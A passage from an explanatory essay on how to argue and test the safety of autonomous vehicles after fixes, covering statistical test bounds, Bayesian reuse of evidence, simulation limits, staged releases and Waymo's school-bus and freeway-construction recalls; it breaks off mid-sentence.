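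| Absence of unreasonable risk | Would society judge the remaining risk acceptable in this context? | Depends on how the developer makes "unreasonable" measurable |

A fixed target, such as Mobileye's one fatality in a billion hours, is easy to state and lets engineers divide the permitted risk among components, but a developer can stop improving once it reaches the number. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from British safety law, a developer must adopt a further measure even after reaching a target, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a radar missed 1 pedestrian in 100 independently of the camera, it would reduce the 12 misses to about 0.12, and the developer would need a good reason to leave it out. The result depends on which measures people think to propose and on the value placed on preventing an injury.

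Comparing the vehicle with human drivers is intuitive, but it requires data on human driving from the same roads and conditions. The safety case also has to specify which drivers are the benchmark, because an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver.

The ISO standards for road vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This criterion can include the other three and can also cover concerns that a count of injuries omits, but it does not produce a number by itself. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

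### Can a good average excuse a repeated violation?

The shuttle that does better than human drivers overall but worse in low sun resembles a real dispute on a smaller scale. If a robotaxi fleet injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers, but its cars repeatedly pass stopped school buses, one could argue that it should keep driving while the company works on a fix, because riders who switch to human drivers would face and cause more danger. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as they did in Austin.

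Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal author of UL 4600, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work that a lower average risk is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that the average can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. If a fleet prevents ten injuries among car passengers but causes two among schoolchildren, total injuries fall but the children are worse off. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have also argued that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. A court would not excuse a person for running a red light because their record was otherwise excellent. Finally, deaths are so rare per mile that nobody can yet estimate a young fleet's fatality rate with confidence, so the lower average may itself be uncertain.

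Waymo's published position is closer to Koopman's than the dispute suggests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already treated compliance with road rules as a separate matter from predicted collisions. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, then set out the company's approach to absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, call the choice between averages and single events a "false choice" and list twelve criteria for releasing new software:

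- Three concern the engineering: system safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation.
- Six concern the driving: collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, compliance with road rules, interactions with vulnerable road users, and high-severity situations.
- Three concern the handling of problems: conservative estimates of how severe a bug could be, risk management, and field safety.

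Under the rules-of-the-road criterion, Waymo compares the predicted rate of certain violations with a separate target, so a low collision rate does not automatically justify a release. A Safety Board makes the final decision and can approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual rollout, a mileage limit or a smaller share of the driving in a city with more rain. According to the 2025 paper, single events have blocked releases and restricted active deployments.

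Whether a developer may offset poor results on one criterion with good results on another is still disputed. Waymo combines the twelve criteria through qualitative judgement, and none formally takes priority. The 2025 paper contains no target values, so an outsider cannot tell how many illegal passes of a school bus would stop a release. Koopman's position implies a limit on such behaviour that applies regardless of how good the other results are.

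For a violation that the company already knows about, a separate limit is a better rule than an average over all driving, because the mitigation can target the dangerous part. For example, a company can protect children at school buses by keeping its cars away from bus routes when children travel to and from school. It does not have to suspend its whole service, so it keeps most of the benefit that the average measures. The case for averages is stronger when no narrow restriction is available and suspending the service would move many trips to more dangerous drivers.

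### Does writing a safety case encourage people to believe it?

A safety case is meant to show that a vehicle is safe, and the people who write it usually want the vehicle to enter service. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a hazard analysis, by contrast, engineers start by looking for ways the system could hurt someone.

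The best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated much of the work as paperwork.

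Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that a well-run process makes people search for objections. One way to do this is to write defeaters into the argument, so that a reviewer can ask why a claim has none. UL 4600's prompts reduce the chance that a writer leaves out an awkward topic. Separating roles also helps. Favarò and colleagues explain that at Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of those who develop and run the safety methods. A further internal reviewer checks the result for bias, though all of these people still work for the company that wants to release the software.

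SMIRK suggests that independent testing alone is not enough. A separate company tested the model, yet the published safety case still used a looser limit than its own requirement and did not address the construction worker. Outside readers can find both problems because Borg and colleagues published the requirements with the results. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for a Waymo release without knowing the targets.

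## How much testing does it take to show that a fix works?

The shuttle's safety case needs test evidence that the retrained detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 2,000 in low sun and still misses only about 1 in 100,000 in other conditions. Suppose the team tests it in 1,000 low-sun encounters and it detects every pedestrian. The result is encouraging, but a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, twice the permitted rate, would also detect everyone in 37% of such tests.

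### The zero-failure bound

If a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, it finds everyone in n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, the team looks for the value at which a test without a miss would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

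p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. A detector with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. If the detector misses anything during the test, a larger number replaces the 3.

| Misses in the test | Number that replaces 3 | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 2,000 | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
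| 1 | 4.74 | 9,500 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 12,600 | 630,000 |

Showing that the repair made nothing worse in other conditions therefore takes 50 times as many encounters as showing that it works in low sun. At full service, the shuttle would have 6,000 low-sun encounters in about six weeks and 300,000 in other conditions in just under four months. With the restriction in force, it has only 5,000 low-sun encounters a year, so the low-sun test would take over 14 months.

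A detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000 averages three misses in 6,000 encounters and passes only 5% of the time, while one that misses 1 in 20,000 passes 74% of the time. In ordinary conditions, the old detector misses 1 in 100,000, and a new one that is equally good would fail the test of 300,000 encounters 95% of the time.

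The safety case allows a slightly higher miss rate, 1 in 76,000, which keeps the total within the agreed 15 misses a year. But this is so close to the old detector's rate of 1 in 100,000 that a new detector just as good would need a test of about 7.5 million encounters, or almost eight years of service, to have an 80% chance of passing.

### Miles and encounters

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to deaths on American roads, which occurred at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years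 of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a vehicle is safe enough, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's own safety comparison uses 170 million miles. But the company kept releasing new software during those miles, so they are not a test of a single version.

For a known problem, distance is also the wrong unit. The shuttle could drive any distance at noon without meeting one pedestrian in low sun. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the probability of failure per scenario instead. The overall probability is the sum, over all kinds of scenario, of

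share of scenarios of this kind × probability of failure in this kind

For the retrained shuttle without a restriction, this is 0.05 × 1/2,000 + 0.95 × 1/100,000, or 34.5 misses per million encounters. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise models a separate failure probability for each situation.

The formula also shows how an overall test can hide a regression. About 87,000 randomly chosen encounters without a miss would support the overall miss rate of 34.5 per million. Only about 4,300 of them would be in low sun, enough to support a miss rate there of at most 1 in 1,450. The rest would support a rate of at most 1 in 27,500 in ordinary light, so the detector's miss rate in ordinary light could have more than tripled without the test revealing it.

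### What counts as one trial

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Successive images of the same pedestrian are not independent, because the same glare can spoil all of them. Suppose a team has 6,000 images, 100 from each of 60 approaches to pedestrians. If the images from one approach always succeed or fail together, the team has only 60 trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2,000.

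If the results within an approach are related but not identical, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of images per approach and r is the correlation between their results. With r = 0.5, the 6,000 images are worth about 119 independent trials. Scenarios can be nearly identical too, for example if a simulator repeats one crossing and moves the sun by a fraction of a degree each time. The same goes for 6,000 encounters with three colleagues in the same jackets.

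In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count one trial for each decision by a runtime monitor, not for each sensor reading. They count only decisions from one narrow set of conditions, such as a junction with traffic lights on a dry day, at 10 to 15 m/s, with one software version. They acknowledge that even these trials are only approximately independent. In their invented example log, the distance to an object falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres over six successive entries, and a cautious assessor might count all six as a single trial.

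The log must also distinguish between kinds of failure. If it records only "failure", nobody can tell whether the shuttle did not detect a pedestrian or stopped unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to be cautious.

*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* notes that such bounds also assume that testers recognise every failure and that each test case is as likely to occur in testing as in real use. If testers notice only half of the missed pedestrians, a test with no recorded misses supports an upper limit of 6/n on the miss rate, not 3/n.

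### Using the same test twice

The bound is also invalid if the team used the test to choose the detector. Suppose the team trains 20 versions, each of which really misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, and tests them all on the same 6,000 encounters. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A team that reports only the best-performing version would then claim 95% confidence for a result that is more likely than not to occur by luck. If the team decides in advance to test 20 versions, it can correct for this by dividing the 5% allowed chance of error equally among them. Each version then needs about 12,000 encounters without a miss.

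This correction is not enough if engineers study the misses and retrain the detector on them, because the detector may learn to handle only those encounters. The engineers then need new encounters for the final test.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents a more elaborate correction for AI agents that developers change repeatedly while reusing stored evaluations. The correction divides the permitted error among the possible sequences of decisions. Comparing the latest version with the first can give a much tighter bound than adding up separate bounds for each accepted change, because it needs only one margin of error.

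### Can the old version's record count?

On the strict view, a retrained detector is a new system, so testing must start again from zero. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that ordinary statistical methods require the failure probability to be the same in testing and in later use. But repeating a long test after every update seems unaffordable, and a short new test may add little evidence compared with years of earlier operation.

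Bayesian inference lets an assessor use the earlier record. Before the test, the assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the results. But nobody has good reasons for every part of the prior, and when the test contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the parts that the assessor had to invent.

Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level". The method then calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with these statements.

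Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that version A of a vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. When version A then drives without a fatality, the worst prior puts a 90% probability on a rate exactly at this goal and 10% on a rate just above the human one. The odds that the vehicle is safe enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by about e^(n × (human rate − goal)), so the vehicle needs

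n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This requirement is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the classical calculation. But it rises to 476 million miles if the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, so the reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence.

Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles and the developer replaces it with version B, for instance after retraining. The number of further fatality-free miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

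| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, B needs far more miles than A did, although the assessor thinks B is probably at least as safe. The assessor had separate reasons to believe that A met the goal, but the only reason to believe that B does is the comparison with A. A's record cannot rule out that A was very safe and B is not. With this kind of prior, a very long record for A can even lower the guaranteed confidence in B, because the safer A turns out to be, the easier it is for B to be worse.

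A developer would struggle to justify 99% confidence in a retrained detector before testing it, because retraining can cause negative flips. That confidence is easier to justify for an added monitor. If the shuttle keeps its detector and gains an independent monitor that can only apply the brakes, the new system will brake for every pedestrian the old one would have braked for. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement", meaning that the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse doesn't depend on how safe the old one really was.

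Under this assumption, more safe driving with the old version never lowers the guaranteed confidence in the new one. But as the old record grows, that guaranteed confidence levels off at the assessor's confidence in the improvement. An assessor who is 90% sure that the monitor does no harm is guaranteed at most 90% confidence in the new version until it has a record of its own. The argument covers only missed pedestrians, because the monitor may cause extra stops and rear-end collisions.

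The shuttle's developer cannot use the figures in the table directly, because they apply to an old version that had no failures and that the assessor had good reasons to trust. The shuttle's old detector missed about 260 pedestrians a year.

Old evidence can lose much of its value when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

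### Choosing the test cases

Testers can save time by selecting difficult scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur, but Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that this is not always the better way to find a fault. Suppose a detector fails in 1 encounter in 10,000, all the failures occur in one kind of scenario, and a team can run 10,000 tests. The team can draw the tests at random from normal driving or divide them equally among 100 kinds of scenario.

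| Where the failures occur | Chance that random tests find none | Chance that equal division finds none |
|---|---|---|
| In a rare kind (0.1% of encounters), where the detector fails 10% of the time | 37% | 0.003% |
| In a common kind (5% of encounters), where it fails 0.2% of the time | 37% | 82% |

Equal division works well for the rare kind, which gets 100 tests instead of the roughly 10 that random driving would provide, but the common kind gets 100 instead of about 500. Zhao and colleagues also point out that finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

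For the shuttle, selecting low-sun encounters is clearly worthwhile because the team already knows the triggering condition. Random driving would take 120,000 encounters to provide the necessary 6,000 in low sun. Results from the selected encounters apply only to low sun, so the team has to weight them by how often low sun occurs to calculate the total risk. The selected encounters must still include the mix of distances, clothing and sun angles that the shuttle will meet in low sun.

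### Replaying recorded drives

The easiest way to check ordinary conditions is to replay recordings. If the shuttle saved them, one year of service provides 950,000 encounters outside low sun. Once both detectors have run on these, reviewers need to examine only the encounters in which the old detector reported a pedestrian and the new one did not, and count each real pedestrian among them as a negative flip.

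If the reviewers find no negative flips in 950,000 encounters, the zero-failure bound on such flips is about 3 a year. Adding the old detector's 9.5 misses gives 12.5, the most that the safety case allows outside low sun. The comparison requires far fewer than 7.5 million encounters because the team tests both detectors on the same pedestrians and has to measure only the difference between them. It relies on the figure of 9.5 being correct. A single negative flip would raise the bound from 3 to 4.7 and push the total over the allowance, unless the new detector also finds some pedestrians whom the old one missed.

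The recordings count only if the team did not use them for training or for choosing the new version. They may also show the same staff walking the same route every morning, in which case the 950,000 encounters amount to fewer than 950,000 independent trials.

Replay is an open-loop test, so it shows what the detector would report but not how the vehicle's response would change what happens next. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with monitors. The recording often shows whether a monitor was right to let the vehicle continue, but if the monitor brakes, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their model of the vehicle and other road users.

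### When simulated tests count

A simulator can run 6,000 low-sun encounters overnight, including some in which a child steps out from behind a van. But if the detector finds everyone, the result puts an upper bound on its miss rate in the simulator, not on the campus.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which simulation can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one with unrealistic defects causes false alarms that waste engineers' time. False confidence is the greater danger when a developer wants to show that a fix works. The paper also cites evidence that failures found in simulation carry over only partly to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

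They also reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that compares only images may show that simulated glare looks realistic without showing that the detector misses the same people in simulated glare as in real glare.

In Luo and colleagues' work on hidden pedestrians, the retrained ReCogDrive model avoided a predicted collision in 76.5% of simulated tests and passed safely in four of five runs with a real car. The results look consistent, but four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 28% and 99%.

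The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues proposes a more systematic check. The team decides how large a difference between the simulated and real failure rates it can tolerate, then tests whether the two estimates are that close with 95% confidence. In their invented example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points:

1. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%.
2. It has 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, or 2.25%. The calculated probability that the difference is within the tolerance is only 83%, so the simulator fails.
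3. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low.
4. The team improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%. The probability is now just above 95%, so the simulator passes.
5. The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

The narrow interval in the last step is for the rate in the simulator. The real rate could differ from it by up to the tolerance, or by more if the 500 road scenarios were unrepresentative.

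A tolerance of 2 percentage points would be useless for the shuttle, because it is 40 times the 0.05% miss rate the developer wants to show. Checking the simulator precisely enough for a rate that low would take thousands of real low-sun encounters, which the team hoped to avoid. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so an inaccurate simulator can pass the check. They therefore also want evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers worked carefully.

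The team can also compare the simulator with real conditions on something that happens in every encounter, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian. It could place a dummy on a closed track in real low sun, rebuild the scene in the simulator, and compare the distances over a few hundred approaches. Close agreement would make the simulated miss rate more credible, but the comparison would not measure the real miss rate.

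### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the operator puts a few vehicles into service and adds more as long as nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast the fleet may grow. It estimates the probability of getting through a fixed future period without a mishap, which is easier to support than a claim that the mishap rate is very low.

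Suppose an assessor starts with 92% confidence that the automated driving has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. Even with the worst assumptions about the other 8%, a mishap-free period then gives 95% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be mishap-free. For example, if the fleet stays the same size, two months without a mishap give 95% confidence that there will be none in the next ten.

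A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. Five vehicles operating for 24 months accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which support another 600. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet completes those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months.

Starting with 92% confidence that the system is faultless may be reasonable for a simple vehicle on a closed site, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for cars on public roads. For the first test cars there, they use an approximation that starts with 80% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 100 million kilometres. A period of driving without accidents then gives 90% confidence that a further period three times as long will also be accident-free. One car in the first month can therefore become three in the second and nine in the third.

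These calculations apply to one unchanged system, so an update during a staged release again raises the question of whether old evidence still counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that several versions may operate at once during a phased update. The operator should therefore record encounters and failures separately for each version.

The shuttle's developer expects 12 misses a year, so the operator cannot promise a period without any. But a trial can reveal a serious regression fairly quickly. If the new detector performs as expected, it will miss about 3 pedestrians in three months. If its miss rate in ordinary conditions has risen fivefold, it will miss about 12.5. The operator could withdraw the new version at the seventh miss within three months. Assuming that reviewers find every miss, the operator would then wrongly withdraw a good detector about 3% of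 the time and correctly withdraw the bad one about 97% of the time. Since up to seven pedestrians would be in danger before the withdrawal, an attendant who can brake should ride in the shuttle throughout the trial.

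## Do fixes hold once the vehicles are back on the road?

During the shuttle's trial, an attendant can brake for any pedestrian the new detector misses. After the trial, the attendant leaves and the campus keeps changing. Builders put up a glass front that reflects the sun, the hospital gives porters dark winter jackets, and the developer installs further updates. The operator needs a way to notice if the fix stops working, or if it never worked as well as expected from the tests.

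### Field indicators

A field indicator is a quantity that the operator measures in service to check whether a claim in the safety case is still true. UL 4600 calls for such indicators. Each one needs a limit and an action for when the value crosses it. The shuttle's operator might use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction removes 90% of low-sun encounters | Low-sun encounters per year | 5,000 | Check the rule for the sun's height |
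| The detector rarely misses pedestrians | Moving objects that the radar registers and the detector does not report, per 10,000 encounters | Twice the value in the trial | Review the recordings and withdraw the shuttle if they show missed pedestrians |
| Retraining did not cause needless braking | Hard stops with nothing in the way, per 1,000 km | The old detector's value | Compare the two versions on the same recordings |

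The first indicator can reveal a problem before any pedestrian is in danger. If the shuttle has 10,000 low-sun encounters a year instead of 5,000, the expected misses in low sun double from 2.5 to 5, even though the detector is as good as before. The total expected misses rise from 12 to 14.5, just below the agreed limit of 15.

Most indicators should be rates, because a plain count grows with the fleet. Suppose a fleet has 20 failures in 4,000 encounters. If a fix halves the failure rate while the number of encounters triples, the fleet will have 30 failures in 12,000 encounters, so the count rises by 50% even though the fix works. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per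 million miles was falling.

An indicator should also not depend on the component it checks, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus will not log an encounter with one. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars passing the buses, so the evidence did not depend on what the cars had perceived.

### Crash reports, recalls and recall queries

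Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. The agency then opened an investigation. The crash-reporting rule does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything, so regulators usually learn of such events from schools, police, passengers or the company itself.

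A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall even if it has already repaired every vehicle, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The filing describes the defect, how the manufacturer found it, and the remedy. If the filing omits the remedy, NHTSA can demand an amended report, as it did for Waymo's flood recall.

The manufacturer then has to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, according to the agency's letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a garage. A company that owns its fleet can update every vehicle remotely within days, but a complete rollout does not show whether the update works.

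If NHTSA has reason to doubt a remedy, it can open a recall query. It asks the manufacturer for information, assesses whether the remedy was adequate, and looks for the causes of any later failures. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

### Four reasons why the behaviour may continue

An unsafe behaviour that continues after a fix has four main explanations. Engineers can often tell them apart by rebuilding the events in a simulator and running the updated software.

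| Explanation | What the engineers would find | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | The updated software still fails in the original event | Reflections from a wet road hid the pedestrians, not the sun itself |
| Incomplete coverage | It handles the original event but fails in a variation of it | The detector copes with the sun ahead but not with its reflection in a window |
| Different fault, same symptom | The repaired part works and another part fails | The detector reports the pedestrian, but the planner ignores the report |
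| More exposure | Failures per encounter have fallen, but encounters have increased | The shuttle's new route passes the main entrance |

If the developer misidentified the cause, it has to start the diagnosis again. If the fix works but exposure has grown, the total risk may still exceed the limit in the safety case. Several explanations can be true at once, and two Waymo recalls show how hard it can be for outsiders to separate them. Neither recall establishes that the fault was in a learned component, because Waymo left the cause field blank in both filings.

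### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver switches off the signals. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why some of its cars stopped but drove on too soon.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the extended stop arm to clear the road.

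This was a regression, since earlier versions had not behaved this way. Developers often use machine learning to predict other road users' behaviour, but Waymo did not disclose how its method works. The failure required both the older feature and the new prediction method, so each may have passed its own tests.

The behaviour would also have been easy to miss in general test driving. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all from the seven weeks between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A closed-loop test of school bus encounters would have been much more likely to find the problem.

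The first known event was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo found the event through field monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and identified the behaviour. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 November to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions.

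With the hotfix, a car should no longer prioritize getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus with active signals. Waymo did not say whether it also corrected the predictions. If it did not, they could still cause problems in other parts of the software that rely on them. The release contained other improvements around school buses, which makes it harder to attribute any later change to the hotfix alone.

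Austin's school district, which wrote to Waymo about 19 violations, also asked the company to stop driving at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Atlanta's schools made a similar request.

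Unlike the update, the restriction would have prevented violations at those times whatever their cause, including causes nobody had found yet. The district also had some evidence that the update was not enough. It told NHTSA that five violations had happened in November after Waymo's software changes.

### How much did the school-bus fix achieve?

Violations continued in the new year. By late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, and the National Transportation Safety Board had opened its own investigation. One of the later violations involved a different fault, because the car had been waiting and drove on after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, not by its own decision. The board is investigating both that violation and another two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined the cause of either.

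On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

"Most" is difficult to interpret without the numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), based on the query's opening document, reports that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix. Between then and the opening of the query, there were roughly 35 weeks of school. If violations continued throughout those weeks, a fix that reduced the weekly number by as much as 74% could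 still have left most of them after the remedy date:

1 − 9/35 ≈ 74%

If the violations stopped in March, along with the citations, there were only about 13 school weeks after the fix, and the reduction in those weeks was at most about 31%. The reduction per encounter would be somewhat larger if the fleet met more school buses each week than before.

Austin's figures don't settle the question. Of the 23 violations up to late January, at most nine came after the software changes: the five in November and four more after the district's letter. The majority that NHTSA places after the changes must therefore include later violations, violations in other cities, or events that the district did not count. The public figures also measure different things. Waymo listed 12 citations related to one software behaviour, the district counted violations recorded by its cameras, and NHTSA's document lists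 eight citations from the district.

Waymo's claim about citations would be good evidence of improvement if it is complete. The company received 12 citations in seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate of 1.7 a week, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, so fewer citations could also mean less enforcement. If the improvement is real, much of it probably came from a later change, since violations had continued for months after the recall remedy.

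The most useful figure would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with active school-bus signals, broken down by software version. Waymo could also separate passes caused by the cars' own decisions from those caused by remote workers' wrong answers. NHTSA may be able to obtain such figures through the query.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within a year, it restricted freeway driving three times because its cars entered closed roads or lanes.

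| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restrictions until Waymo had introduced operational mitigations |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | New restrictions, a recall and a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes | No new restriction yet |
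| 9 November | Three more cars did the same | A ban in California, a nationwide pause and a second recall |

The first two rows come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After the Phoenix events, the company introduced measures to improve its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. These measures seem well suited to planned closures, which an operator can learn about in advance and mark on its maps.

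The earlier measures did not prevent the events of 18 May. Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures might have kept the cars away from a particular site, but it would not have corrected either problem. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars that May, told CBS that his car sped up among construction signs and lights and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

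On 19 May, Waymo again restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. On 8 June, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began installing the update on 16 June, started resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all the vehicles by 29 June.

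This sequence was better than the one in the school-bus case because the restriction protected people while the engineers worked on the software. But only nine days passed between the first installations and the return to the freeway, which was too little time to learn much about how the new version performed in service.

Waymo's filing lists three days on which cars entered a closure in the roughly 27 weeks between the start of passenger service on freeways and 19 May, or one every nine weeks. Counting days is safer than counting cars, because cars that enter the same closure on the same night share a cause. To show with 95% confidence that such days had become less frequent, Waymo would have needed about 3 × 9 = 27 weeks of freeway driving without one. This figure is approximate, because Waymo mentioned other events that it did not list, and its April restrictions shortened the time during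 which cars could enter a closure.

The second recall lists events from 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. Suppose there were none in those 14 weeks. The probability of such a gap, if the update had changed nothing, is

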